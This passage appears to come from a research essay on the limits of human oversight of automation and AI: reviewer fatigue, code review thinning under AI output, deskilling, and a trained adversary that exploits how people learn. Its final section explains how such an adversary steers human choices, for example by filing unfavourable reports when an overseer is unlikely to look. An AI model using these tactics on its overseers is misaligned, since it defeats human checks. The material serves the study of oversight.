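Besides approving requests without reading them, people also miss errors while they are actively checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it failed the automatic tests, and a comment explained why. In the last two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the stated requirements but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that passing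 the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet they had done some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 tasks the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Testing it with a cancelled charge looked relevant but couldn't reveal the defect, whereas testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise it.

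A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained six people. Overall, silent defects were also no easier to catch after a visible failure than before one, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call this pattern suggestive.

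The tasks were short and low-stakes, and some defects were far harder to find than others. Even so, the results suggest that rest would solve only part of the problem. A well-rested official may still make a generic check, such as calling the plant to ask whether everything is all right. She would learn more by asking for the chlorine level at the time of the cloudy reading.

### Twice the code and fewer comments

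*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the shared version. By April 2026, active developers were writing 44.3 pull requests a month on average, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2.

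| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers had too many pull requests to read, but they hadn't stopped reading the AI-written ones. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others.

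He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. This is decent evidence against a sudden rise in obvious breakages, because developers would probably have undone those quickly.

The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence that review was as good as before. A revert requires someone to notice the defect, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is easier than patching it. The rate therefore doesn't capture undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain next year. When fewer people read the code, fewer are also in a position to notice defects. And because the number of changes tripled, a flat rate still means about three times as many reverts.

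The flat rate has at least three possible explanations. AI review may have caught the defects that people used to catch, human comments may never have caught many serious ones, or the defects may not have surfaced yet. The company could start to tell these explanations apart by having experts closely review a random sample of merged changes, including some that no human had read. He and colleagues also looked at bug fixes by the change's author in the two weeks after a merge and found no warning sign, but they couldn't link the fixes to particular files.

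The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and a public target, so it isn't typical. A broader study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), found that human comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Reviewers could be paying less attention to each line, or the code changes could be longer, since a reviewer who finds the same two problems in a change twice as long leaves half as many comments per line.

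### Fatigue from supervising AI

Workers report that this sort of supervision tires them. Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the US. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", defined in the question as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. In *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, Rogelberg (2026) writes that workers whose AI tools needed close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. Self-rated productivity peaked at three tools and fell at four or more.

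The 14% is hard to interpret because the question named AI as the cause and asked whether this had ever happened. Respondents weren't randomly assigned to their tools, so those with four may have had more demanding jobs. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* notes that all the data are self-reported, that the strain may pass as people adapt, and that the consulting firm sells advice on AI projects. In the same survey, people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores, so the strain seems to depend on how people use AI.

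In an experiment on reading code, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased people's workload regardless of experience, apparently because they had to both understand the code and compare it with what the AI said about it. Accountability may add to the workload. A programmer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through AI output line by line because they would be held responsible for it. The people who take oversight most seriously may therefore tire first.

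### Interruptions and shrinking attention spans

Alerts also interrupt other work. Westbrook and colleagues (2010) watched 98 nurses give more than 4,000 doses of medicine and found that each interruption was associated with about 12% more errors. Busy wards have more interruptions and more errors, so the interruptions may not have caused all of the extra errors. In an office experiment reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that interrupted people finished their emails faster and just as well, but felt more stress and time pressure, which a manager who looked only at output would have missed.

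The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from a trial involving phones. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 467 people. An app blocked the internet on participants' phones for two weeks, but they could still call, text and use other computers. One group started at once and the other two weeks later, so the second group served as a comparison. To test attention, the researchers asked participants to press a key when they saw a picture of a city, but not when they saw an occasional picture of mountains.

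Performance improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. But only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, and everyone knew which group they were in. The block also led people to exercise more and spend more time with others, so the trial can't show whether fewer interruptions were responsible. If two weeks can produce such an improvement, any harm from phones is probably not permanent. The trial didn't test AI tools or attention at work.

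This evidence doesn't support the popular claim that the average attention span has shrunk to eight seconds. A 2015 Microsoft marketing report spread that figure, and journalists who looked for the research behind it found none. The psychologist Gloria Mark has measured how long people look at one screen before switching, which fell from about two and a half minutes in 2004 to around 47 seconds in more recent studies. Her figures describe how people behave when they have many things to look at, not how long they are able to concentrate. Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2024) pooled results from a standard concentration test taken between 1990 and 2021 and found that adults had improved moderately. The test takes only a few minutes, so it can't show whether people have become worse at watching a dial for two hours.

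### Fewer alerts, breaks and limits

Ranking alerts by severity is among the best-supported ways to get people to heed them. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction warnings. One showed all the warnings alike, and the other sorted them into three levels. Doctors accepted 29% of the warnings in the hospital with levels and 10% in the other. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the software in the hospital with levels didn't let doctors proceed past those, so the 100% isn't evidence of greater attention. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

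Agents can also be safer when they ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of reviewers who tire. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, and the ten riskiest account for 80% of the dangers. If it asks only about those ten, a fresh reviewer who catches 60% of the dangers she sees will stop 48% of all dangers. If it asks about all 200, she sees every danger but may tire and catch only 20%. Nobody has yet measured how many requests work best for real reviewers.

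It may also help to ask people to approve larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach, not because they spot a danger, but they seem to be reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, forbidding some outright and making mistakes easy to undo. These proposals are untested, and some harm can't be undone, such as when residents have already drunk unsafe water. Research on visual search gives some support for letting people undo mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer, because many misses were hasty key presses.

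Batching means delivering messages together at set times. In a two-week experiment by Fitz and colleagues (2019), people who received their phone notifications three times a day felt more attentive and less stressed than those who received them as usual, while people who got none became more anxious. Rogelberg reports that researchers at Berkeley similarly recommend setting aside a block of time each day for AI tools. The official could receive routine maintenance notices in batches, but a contamination alarm must arrive immediately.

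Rotation is the oldest remedy. When Mackworth's participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their detection barely declined. EU airport security rules also normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images before a break of at least ten. Rotation requires more staff and more handovers, and the next person may not hear about a reading that looked slightly odd.

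Handing part of the review to another AI system doesn't necessarily reduce the load. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after software projects adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. The increase came partly from contributors becoming more active and getting more work done.

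An employer can also cap how much one person reviews. US law has long limited laboratory staff who examine cervical smears for cancer to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours. He and colleagues recommend that software companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output. A limit works only if the employer plans for the work that exceeds it. The water authority would have to decide in advance whether the official's unread alarms go to a colleague, wait until morning or close the plant automatically.

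## Loss of skill when automation does the work

Breaks and shorter alarm lists help an official who is too tired to read a sensor log properly, but not one who has forgotten how. After three years of morning briefings, she may no longer remember which readings to compare or how quickly cloudy water normally clears.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained how automation could erode the skill of people who run industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operators then have to watch the system and take over when it fails. Systems tend to fail in unusual conditions, so taking over requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day. Operators used to get their skill from running the plant on ordinary days, which the system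 now does for them.

Bainbridge expected both physical and mental skills to decline. A practised operator brings a process back on target with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas someone out of practice overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn which strategies work by trying them and seeing the results, which a classroom course can't replace.

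The damage could take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so they have skills their successors won't have. The water official read raw sensor logs for ten years before the briefings arrived. Her replacement will have read only briefings, so the authority can't use her performance to predict how the replacement will cope. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

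### Three kinds of decline

Suppose the briefing system breaks down and the official on duty misjudges the water. She may have lost the ability to read the log, which is called deskilling. She may never have learned to read it because the system was there from her first day, which is called never-skilling. Or she may still be able to read it but not try very hard, because work that took a minute with the system now takes three hours.

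In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect never-skilling. They argue that people acquire an ability by attempting something, failing and revising, and that studying finished work is no substitute. If a tool does the attempting and revising, the learner gets a good result but develops little of the ability to produce it.

All three problems lower performance on the first day without the system. They should look different later, judging by what psychologists know about learning in general:

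| Problem | Could she do it before? | First day without the system | After some unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Yes | Worse than before | Recovers fairly fast, since relearning is usually quicker than learning |
| Never-skilling | No | Poor | Improves at a beginner's pace |
| Passing drop in effort | Yes | Worse than before | Back to normal without training |

People may struggle without automation because they need time to readjust, have lost a skill or never learned it, and real cases will mix these causes. An employer who can't distinguish these causes may send someone on a course when she only needed a few days to readjust, or wait for a new recruit to recover a skill she never learned.

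### Which of a pilot's skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

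*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes aviation as the best-established model of how automation affects skill. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who used automation had difficulty with tasks that required a certain kind of thinking. This is worrying for the official, whose job consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking. However, Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots before they began using automation, so some of them may never have been good at these tasks.

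Hand-flying skill may be less durable than that study suggests. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice seems to matter for both kinds of skill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

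The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as she works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and was off on others. The study compared examinations from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged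 28 years of experience.

The study was observational and had no comparison clinics without AI, so other changes between the two periods may have affected the result. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. When the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI arrived, equivalent to a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to about 21.5%. Age and sex don't explain the result, but other differences between the patients might, such as the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

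Margondai and colleagues also summarise critics' objection that the study didn't report withdrawal times (how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out). If the doctors moved faster on days without AI, they may have kept their skill but taken less care.

Another objection to the idea that skill was really lost is that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. This is less convincing for the number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is proportionally the same as the fall in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the data can't rule out a rise or fall of up to about half.

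Lack of practice doesn't explain the fall very well. After the system arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the study (648 of 1,382) without it. People with decades of experience are unlikely to lose a skill in three months while using it that often. A change in habits or effort seems more likely. In Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the study's researchers suggest that exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A letter to the journal from Levartovsky and colleagues cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI. Doctors who get used to waiting for the system to mark something may keep waiting when they work without it.

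Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame can concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. That could be worth some loss of skill at spotting growths, but Budzyń's study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. Budzyń's team replied that their study was designed to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needs trials to establish whether the effect is real.

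### Does the gain outweigh the loss?

Even if the loss is real, AI may do more good on the days when it's on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic uses AI in a share s of its examinations, and unaided detection falls by 6.0 points, the average change is

8.1 × s − 6.0 × (1 − s).

This is positive when s is above about 43%. But the doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have been using AI with other patients, so their unaided detection may already have fallen. If it had fallen by the full 6.0 points, AI would add only 2.1 points to the old rate, and the clinic would have to use it in about 74% of examinations to raise its overall detection rate above the old one. The calculation assumes that the disputed 6.0-point fall is accurate and that all adenomas are equally important. The loss of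 skill would matter little to a clinic that always used AI, unless the system broke down.

Recent evidence on how much AI improves detection is mixed. Margondai and colleagues mention a trial in routine care that found no benefit from the same type of AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a much larger study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, which found that AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill level.

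Doctors at a Japanese hospital didn't show the decline seen in Poland. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) tracked examinations there from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI kept improving, particularly among doctors who were already good. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. It is reassuring about lasting loss, because a skill has much longer to fade in three years than in three months. But the result comes from a single hospital, and the improvement may have had nothing to do with AI.

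*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, draws a more worrying conclusion. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, but this would explain the whole difference only if doctors with AI missed more than half of the cancers. It seems at least as likely that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, although the letter describes the groups as well matched.

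### Taking AI away after ten minutes

Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI can rule out differences between patients or workers as an explanation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the answers, so they could just type "answer?". Others practised alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three test problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

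| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had an attrition problem because the two groups lost different kinds of people. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the group without AI, but such people in the AI group could copy the answers and stay in. The AI group lost 6 of its 191 members and the other group lost 43 of 163, so the experiment compared a group of mixed ability with one that had lost many of its weakest members.

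The second experiment addressed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared and using that test to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of their participants, about 12% and 13%, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. Much of the first result may therefore have come from attrition. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, and it was 7 points among people who had answered all the opening questions correctly. The difference in skipping was not significant in this experiment.

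Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in problems solved, so a good part of the gap may come from people who didn't try. The rest could come from practice, because the people without AI had just worked through about eleven problems themselves. Ten minutes is too short to forget how to multiply fractions, so the results provide little evidence about deskilling. They fit a temporary drop in effort combined with a missed chance to improve.

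The effect also depended on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the opening questions, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were already worse at fractions. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to finish quickly may have both asked for answers and given up sooner.

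### Learning a new skill with help

The clearest evidence of harm comes from people still learning. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some practised mathematics with an open chatbot that would give them answers, some used a guided tutor that encouraged them to work through the problem, and the rest practised as usual.

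| Group | Practice score compared with ordinary lessons | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Practice scores alone would have led a school to overrate both tools. The guided tutor more than doubled those scores but had no clear benefit in the exam. Students who used the open chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less, either.

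Programmers can miss out on learning in the same way. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) of Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a coding task with a programming library that was new to them. According to Lenharo, those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The group with the assistant did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI system's work. The study was small, and the quiz came straight after the task. The quiz tested new learning, so the result doesn't show that the engineers lost skills they already had.

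Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points participants lost when they requested help. The 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes during which two of the three groups could request help, and then alone again. Each request revealed the position of one object and took away 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned one point.

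All three groups got faster with practice. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. This pattern is consistent with cheap help slowing learning, but the differences are weak by the usual statistical standards. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

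In the researchers' statistical model, which accounted for initial ability and independent effort, the number of requests for help wasn't associated with how much people improved. People improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking. Working alone may not have caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't assign people to do it, and someone who enjoys puzzles will probably both persist longer and learn more. People's performance with help was also too high an estimate of how well they would later do alone. A manager who assesses the official's judgement from her work with the briefing system could overestimate it in the same way.

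### What would show lasting loss

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, apart from the one in schools, and tested people too soon afterwards to show whether a gap persists. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic with or without ChatGPT, and those who had used it remembered less. This suggests that poor learning can have lasting effects, but the students were new to the topic, so the study did not test whether people lose skills they already have.

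Studies of experienced workers need a different design. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system for over a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Of the cases here, this is the closest to the official's. But people forget tasks they haven't done for ten years, whether a machine or a colleague took them over.

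A proper test would have to separate the effect of automation from ordinary forgetting. A water company with 90 experienced officials could randomly assign 30 to use AI briefings, 30 to keep reading logs and 30 to do other work. It would test everyone without AI at the start, after six months, and after a further two weeks in which they all read logs. If the briefing group declined as much as the group doing other work, using the system would be no worse for skill than spending six months away from the logs. If the briefing group declined more, people would have picked up habits from the system that did additional harm. Recovery within the two weeks would point to rustiness or low effort rather than lasting loss.

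Following people over time isn't enough to show that AI use weakens skill unless there is a comparison group. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. Accuracy ranged from 95% on the simplest problem to 48% on the most complex, but the range reflects differences between problems rather than a decline over time. The study had no control group, and the researchers say it can't establish causes or long-term trends in skill.

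### Skills that people can afford to lose

Using a tool doesn't always weaken a skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The second finding is weaker evidence, because people whose minds are failing may stop using computers. Neither finding is about tools that write and reason, which Margondai and colleagues think could be different, though they regard the question as open.

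A skill is worth keeping if someone will need it when the system fails or to judge whether the system is right. The official can safely forget how to calculate a weekly average by hand, but not what a failing filter looks like in the readings. People sometimes misjudge which skills they will need. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

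AI can also teach people skills they keep using without it. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced a system that suggested replies during live chats. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and new and less skilled agents improved the most. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. This is evidence from real work, although the outages were not a planned experiment and all the agents worked for one firm.

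Tsipursky suggests that the support agents learned because they adapted each suggestion, saw how the customer reacted and then handled another case, while the students could copy a finished answer. No study has tested this explanation directly, but if it is correct, the official is poorly placed to learn, because she receives a finished conclusion and may not find out for weeks, if ever, whether it was right.

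### Practice, guided help and feedback

To prevent loss of skill, Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with AI switched off, in routine work or in a simulator, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Separate records are useful because an overall average can rise while unaided performance falls. The Polish results raise doubts about unaided practice, because those doctors already had AI-free days and their detection fell on those days. Working without the system may preserve a skill only if people get feedback and have a reason to try, as they would in a simulator that shows them what they missed.

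One morning a month, the official at the water authority could judge the plant from the raw readings and write down her conclusion before reading the briefing. She would then compare her conclusion with the briefing, and later with the laboratory results. A full check takes three hours, so this would take 36 hours a year. A new recruit would need much more of this practice, ideally before seeing any briefings. No experiment has established how much practice is enough for either of them.

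Guided help is the alternative when people need the system every day. The tutor in Bastani's experiment avoided the harm caused by the open chatbot. But a tool that withholds answers can frustrate weaker learners, and users can switch to one that doesn't. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a way to change what people asked for. In its preregistered experiment, run in August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then took a test of six without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only when someone explicitly asked for one.

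After each problem, some participants got feedback that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked the assistant for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. The points weren't worth money.

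| Condition | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Access to AI alone did no detectable harm, perhaps because people had to ask for the answer, which fewer than 40% ever did. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues.

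Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. Both results passed the preregistered one-sided tests, but the usual two-sided confidence interval for the improvement in test scores just includes no effect. People who got feedback also did no better than those who had practised without AI, so at best feedback prevented a loss of skill.

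The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one too in 70% of cases without feedback and 56% with it. With points, people asked for help on fewer problems, but the points didn't clearly reduce requests for full answers, and test scores didn't improve.

Similar feedback might show the official that she has accepted the last thirty briefings without opening the annex and hasn't interpreted a raw reading since March. It is unknown whether this would work on an experienced official, because the participants practised school arithmetic for a single session. She also has a decision to make about a water plant and may reasonably postpone learning, whereas the participants were there to practise.

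## Finding weaknesses with a trained adversary

A record of the official accepting thirty briefings in a row could also help someone else predict when she will accept the next one. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020, *PNAS*) turned this kind of prediction into a general method for finding how people's choices can be steered. Its adversary only controls which choices are rewarded, or what people see next. It uses no arguments or flattery, unlike the agents that Sabour and colleagues tested in conversation.

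The idea comes from computer vision, where researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a program misclassify it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such changes also affect people's judgements, though far less. Dezfouli and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in how people learn from experience.

### Building the adversary in three steps

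The first step is to train a "learner model" on choices that people made when nobody was trying to steer them. It is a small recurrent neural network, a program that keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. After each turn, it takes in what the person chose, what reward they got and what is now on the screen. It then gives each possible next choice a probability. Training adjusts the network's settings, written Θ, to make the following loss as small as possible:

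L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₙₜ(aₙₜ)

Here aₙₜ is what person n chose on turn t, and πₙₜ(aₙₜ) is the probability the model gave to that choice. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all turns and all people. A choice the model gave 80% adds 0.22 to the loss, and one it gave 20% adds 1.61, so confident mistakes add the most.

The second step is to train the adversary by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The adversary plays the task against the learner model, whose settings are now fixed, and scores whenever this simulated person does what the researchers want. Training maximises the total score over the whole task, so the adversary can learn to give something up early for a larger gain later. Real people would be far too slow for this training, since it takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

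The third step is to test the adversary on new people. Each person now makes the choices instead of the learner model. The model tracks those choices to keep its summary up to date, and the adversary uses the summary to decide what to do next. Dezfouli and colleagues call this a closed-loop adversary. They also built an open-loop one, which gets no information about how the person responds.

### Twenty-five rewards on each side

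In the first experiment, people repeatedly chose between a left square and a right square. A smiley face meant they had earned a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole task, so it couldn't simply make one square pay more often. The researchers chose one square in advance as the target.

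The researchers trained the learner model on 484 people from an earlier study and tested the adversary on 157 others. The second group chose the target square 70% of the time on average, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

The adversary could do this because people only saw the result for the square they picked. A reward on the other square counted towards that square's 25, but they didn't see it. Suppose someone is 90% likely to pick the target on a particular turn, and so has a 10% chance of seeing a reward on the other square. If the adversary places all 25 of the other square's rewards on turns like this, the person will see two or three of them on average. If it places the target's 25 rewards on such turns too, they will see 22 or 23. The real adversary couldn't predict people this well, but it used the same principle.

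In one simulated game, the adversary first rewarded the target square several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards while she was unlikely to choose that square. It put rewards on the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep her there and saved rewards for later. When she strayed, it briefly put more rewards on the target to bring her back. Another simulated person tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after she had left it.

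A contractor could similarly mislead the water official without hiding any reports. If he can choose when to file unfavourable ones, he can file them on days when she is unlikely to open the annex. An inspector who counted the reports at the end of the year would find none missing.

### Rare signals and a trust game

The second experiment used a go/no-go task, in which people press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. Of the 350 signals, 10% were rare. An open-loop adversary could change only the timing of the rare signals. The researchers trained the learner model on data from 770 people who had seen the rare signals at random times. Against the adversary, 139 new people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

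The adversary put more of the rare signals towards the end, when people in the random version had made more mistakes. It didn't put all of them there, probably because a cluster would have kept people alert. An attacker who knows when a reviewer's attention fades can cause extra mistakes this way without making the danger harder to see. The researchers left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so if the adversary pushed some people over that limit, its true effect was larger than reported.

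The third experiment was a ten-round game between an investor and a trustee. In each round, the investor gets 20 units of money and sends some of it to the trustee. The researchers triple that amount, and the trustee chooses how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The researchers based the learner model on 232 people who had played against a trustee that made random repayments. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

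Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee. They trained a second adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. Against 155 people, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the first adversary.

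The fair adversary also had to steer people. An investor who sends only 4 units keeps 16 while the trustee gets 12, so they end the round unequal even if the trustee returns nothing. If she sends 10, the trustee gets 30 and can return 10, which leaves both with 20. So the fair adversary, like the greedy one, repaid generously at the start to raise investments. Its early generosity was a fairly good guide to its later behaviour, unlike the greedy adversary's. The researchers used the same method for both adversaries and changed only the score.

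### An adversary for the wrong learner

An adversary's tactics give a rough map of where people's choices in a task can be pushed. The map depends on whose choices the researchers used to draw it. They also trained an adversary for the two-square task against Q-learning, a textbook rule for learning from rewards. Q-learning keeps an estimate of what each option is worth and updates it after each choice:

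new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

If α is 0.1 and the old estimate is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.55. The researchers then let each adversary play against the learner model built for the other. An adversary with no influence would score about 50%.

| Adversary trained against | Opponent | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Model of Q-learning | Model of Q-learning | 73.8% |
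| Model of Q-learning | Model of people | 58.1% |
| Model of people | Model of people | 76.4% |
| Model of people | Model of Q-learning | 55.2% |

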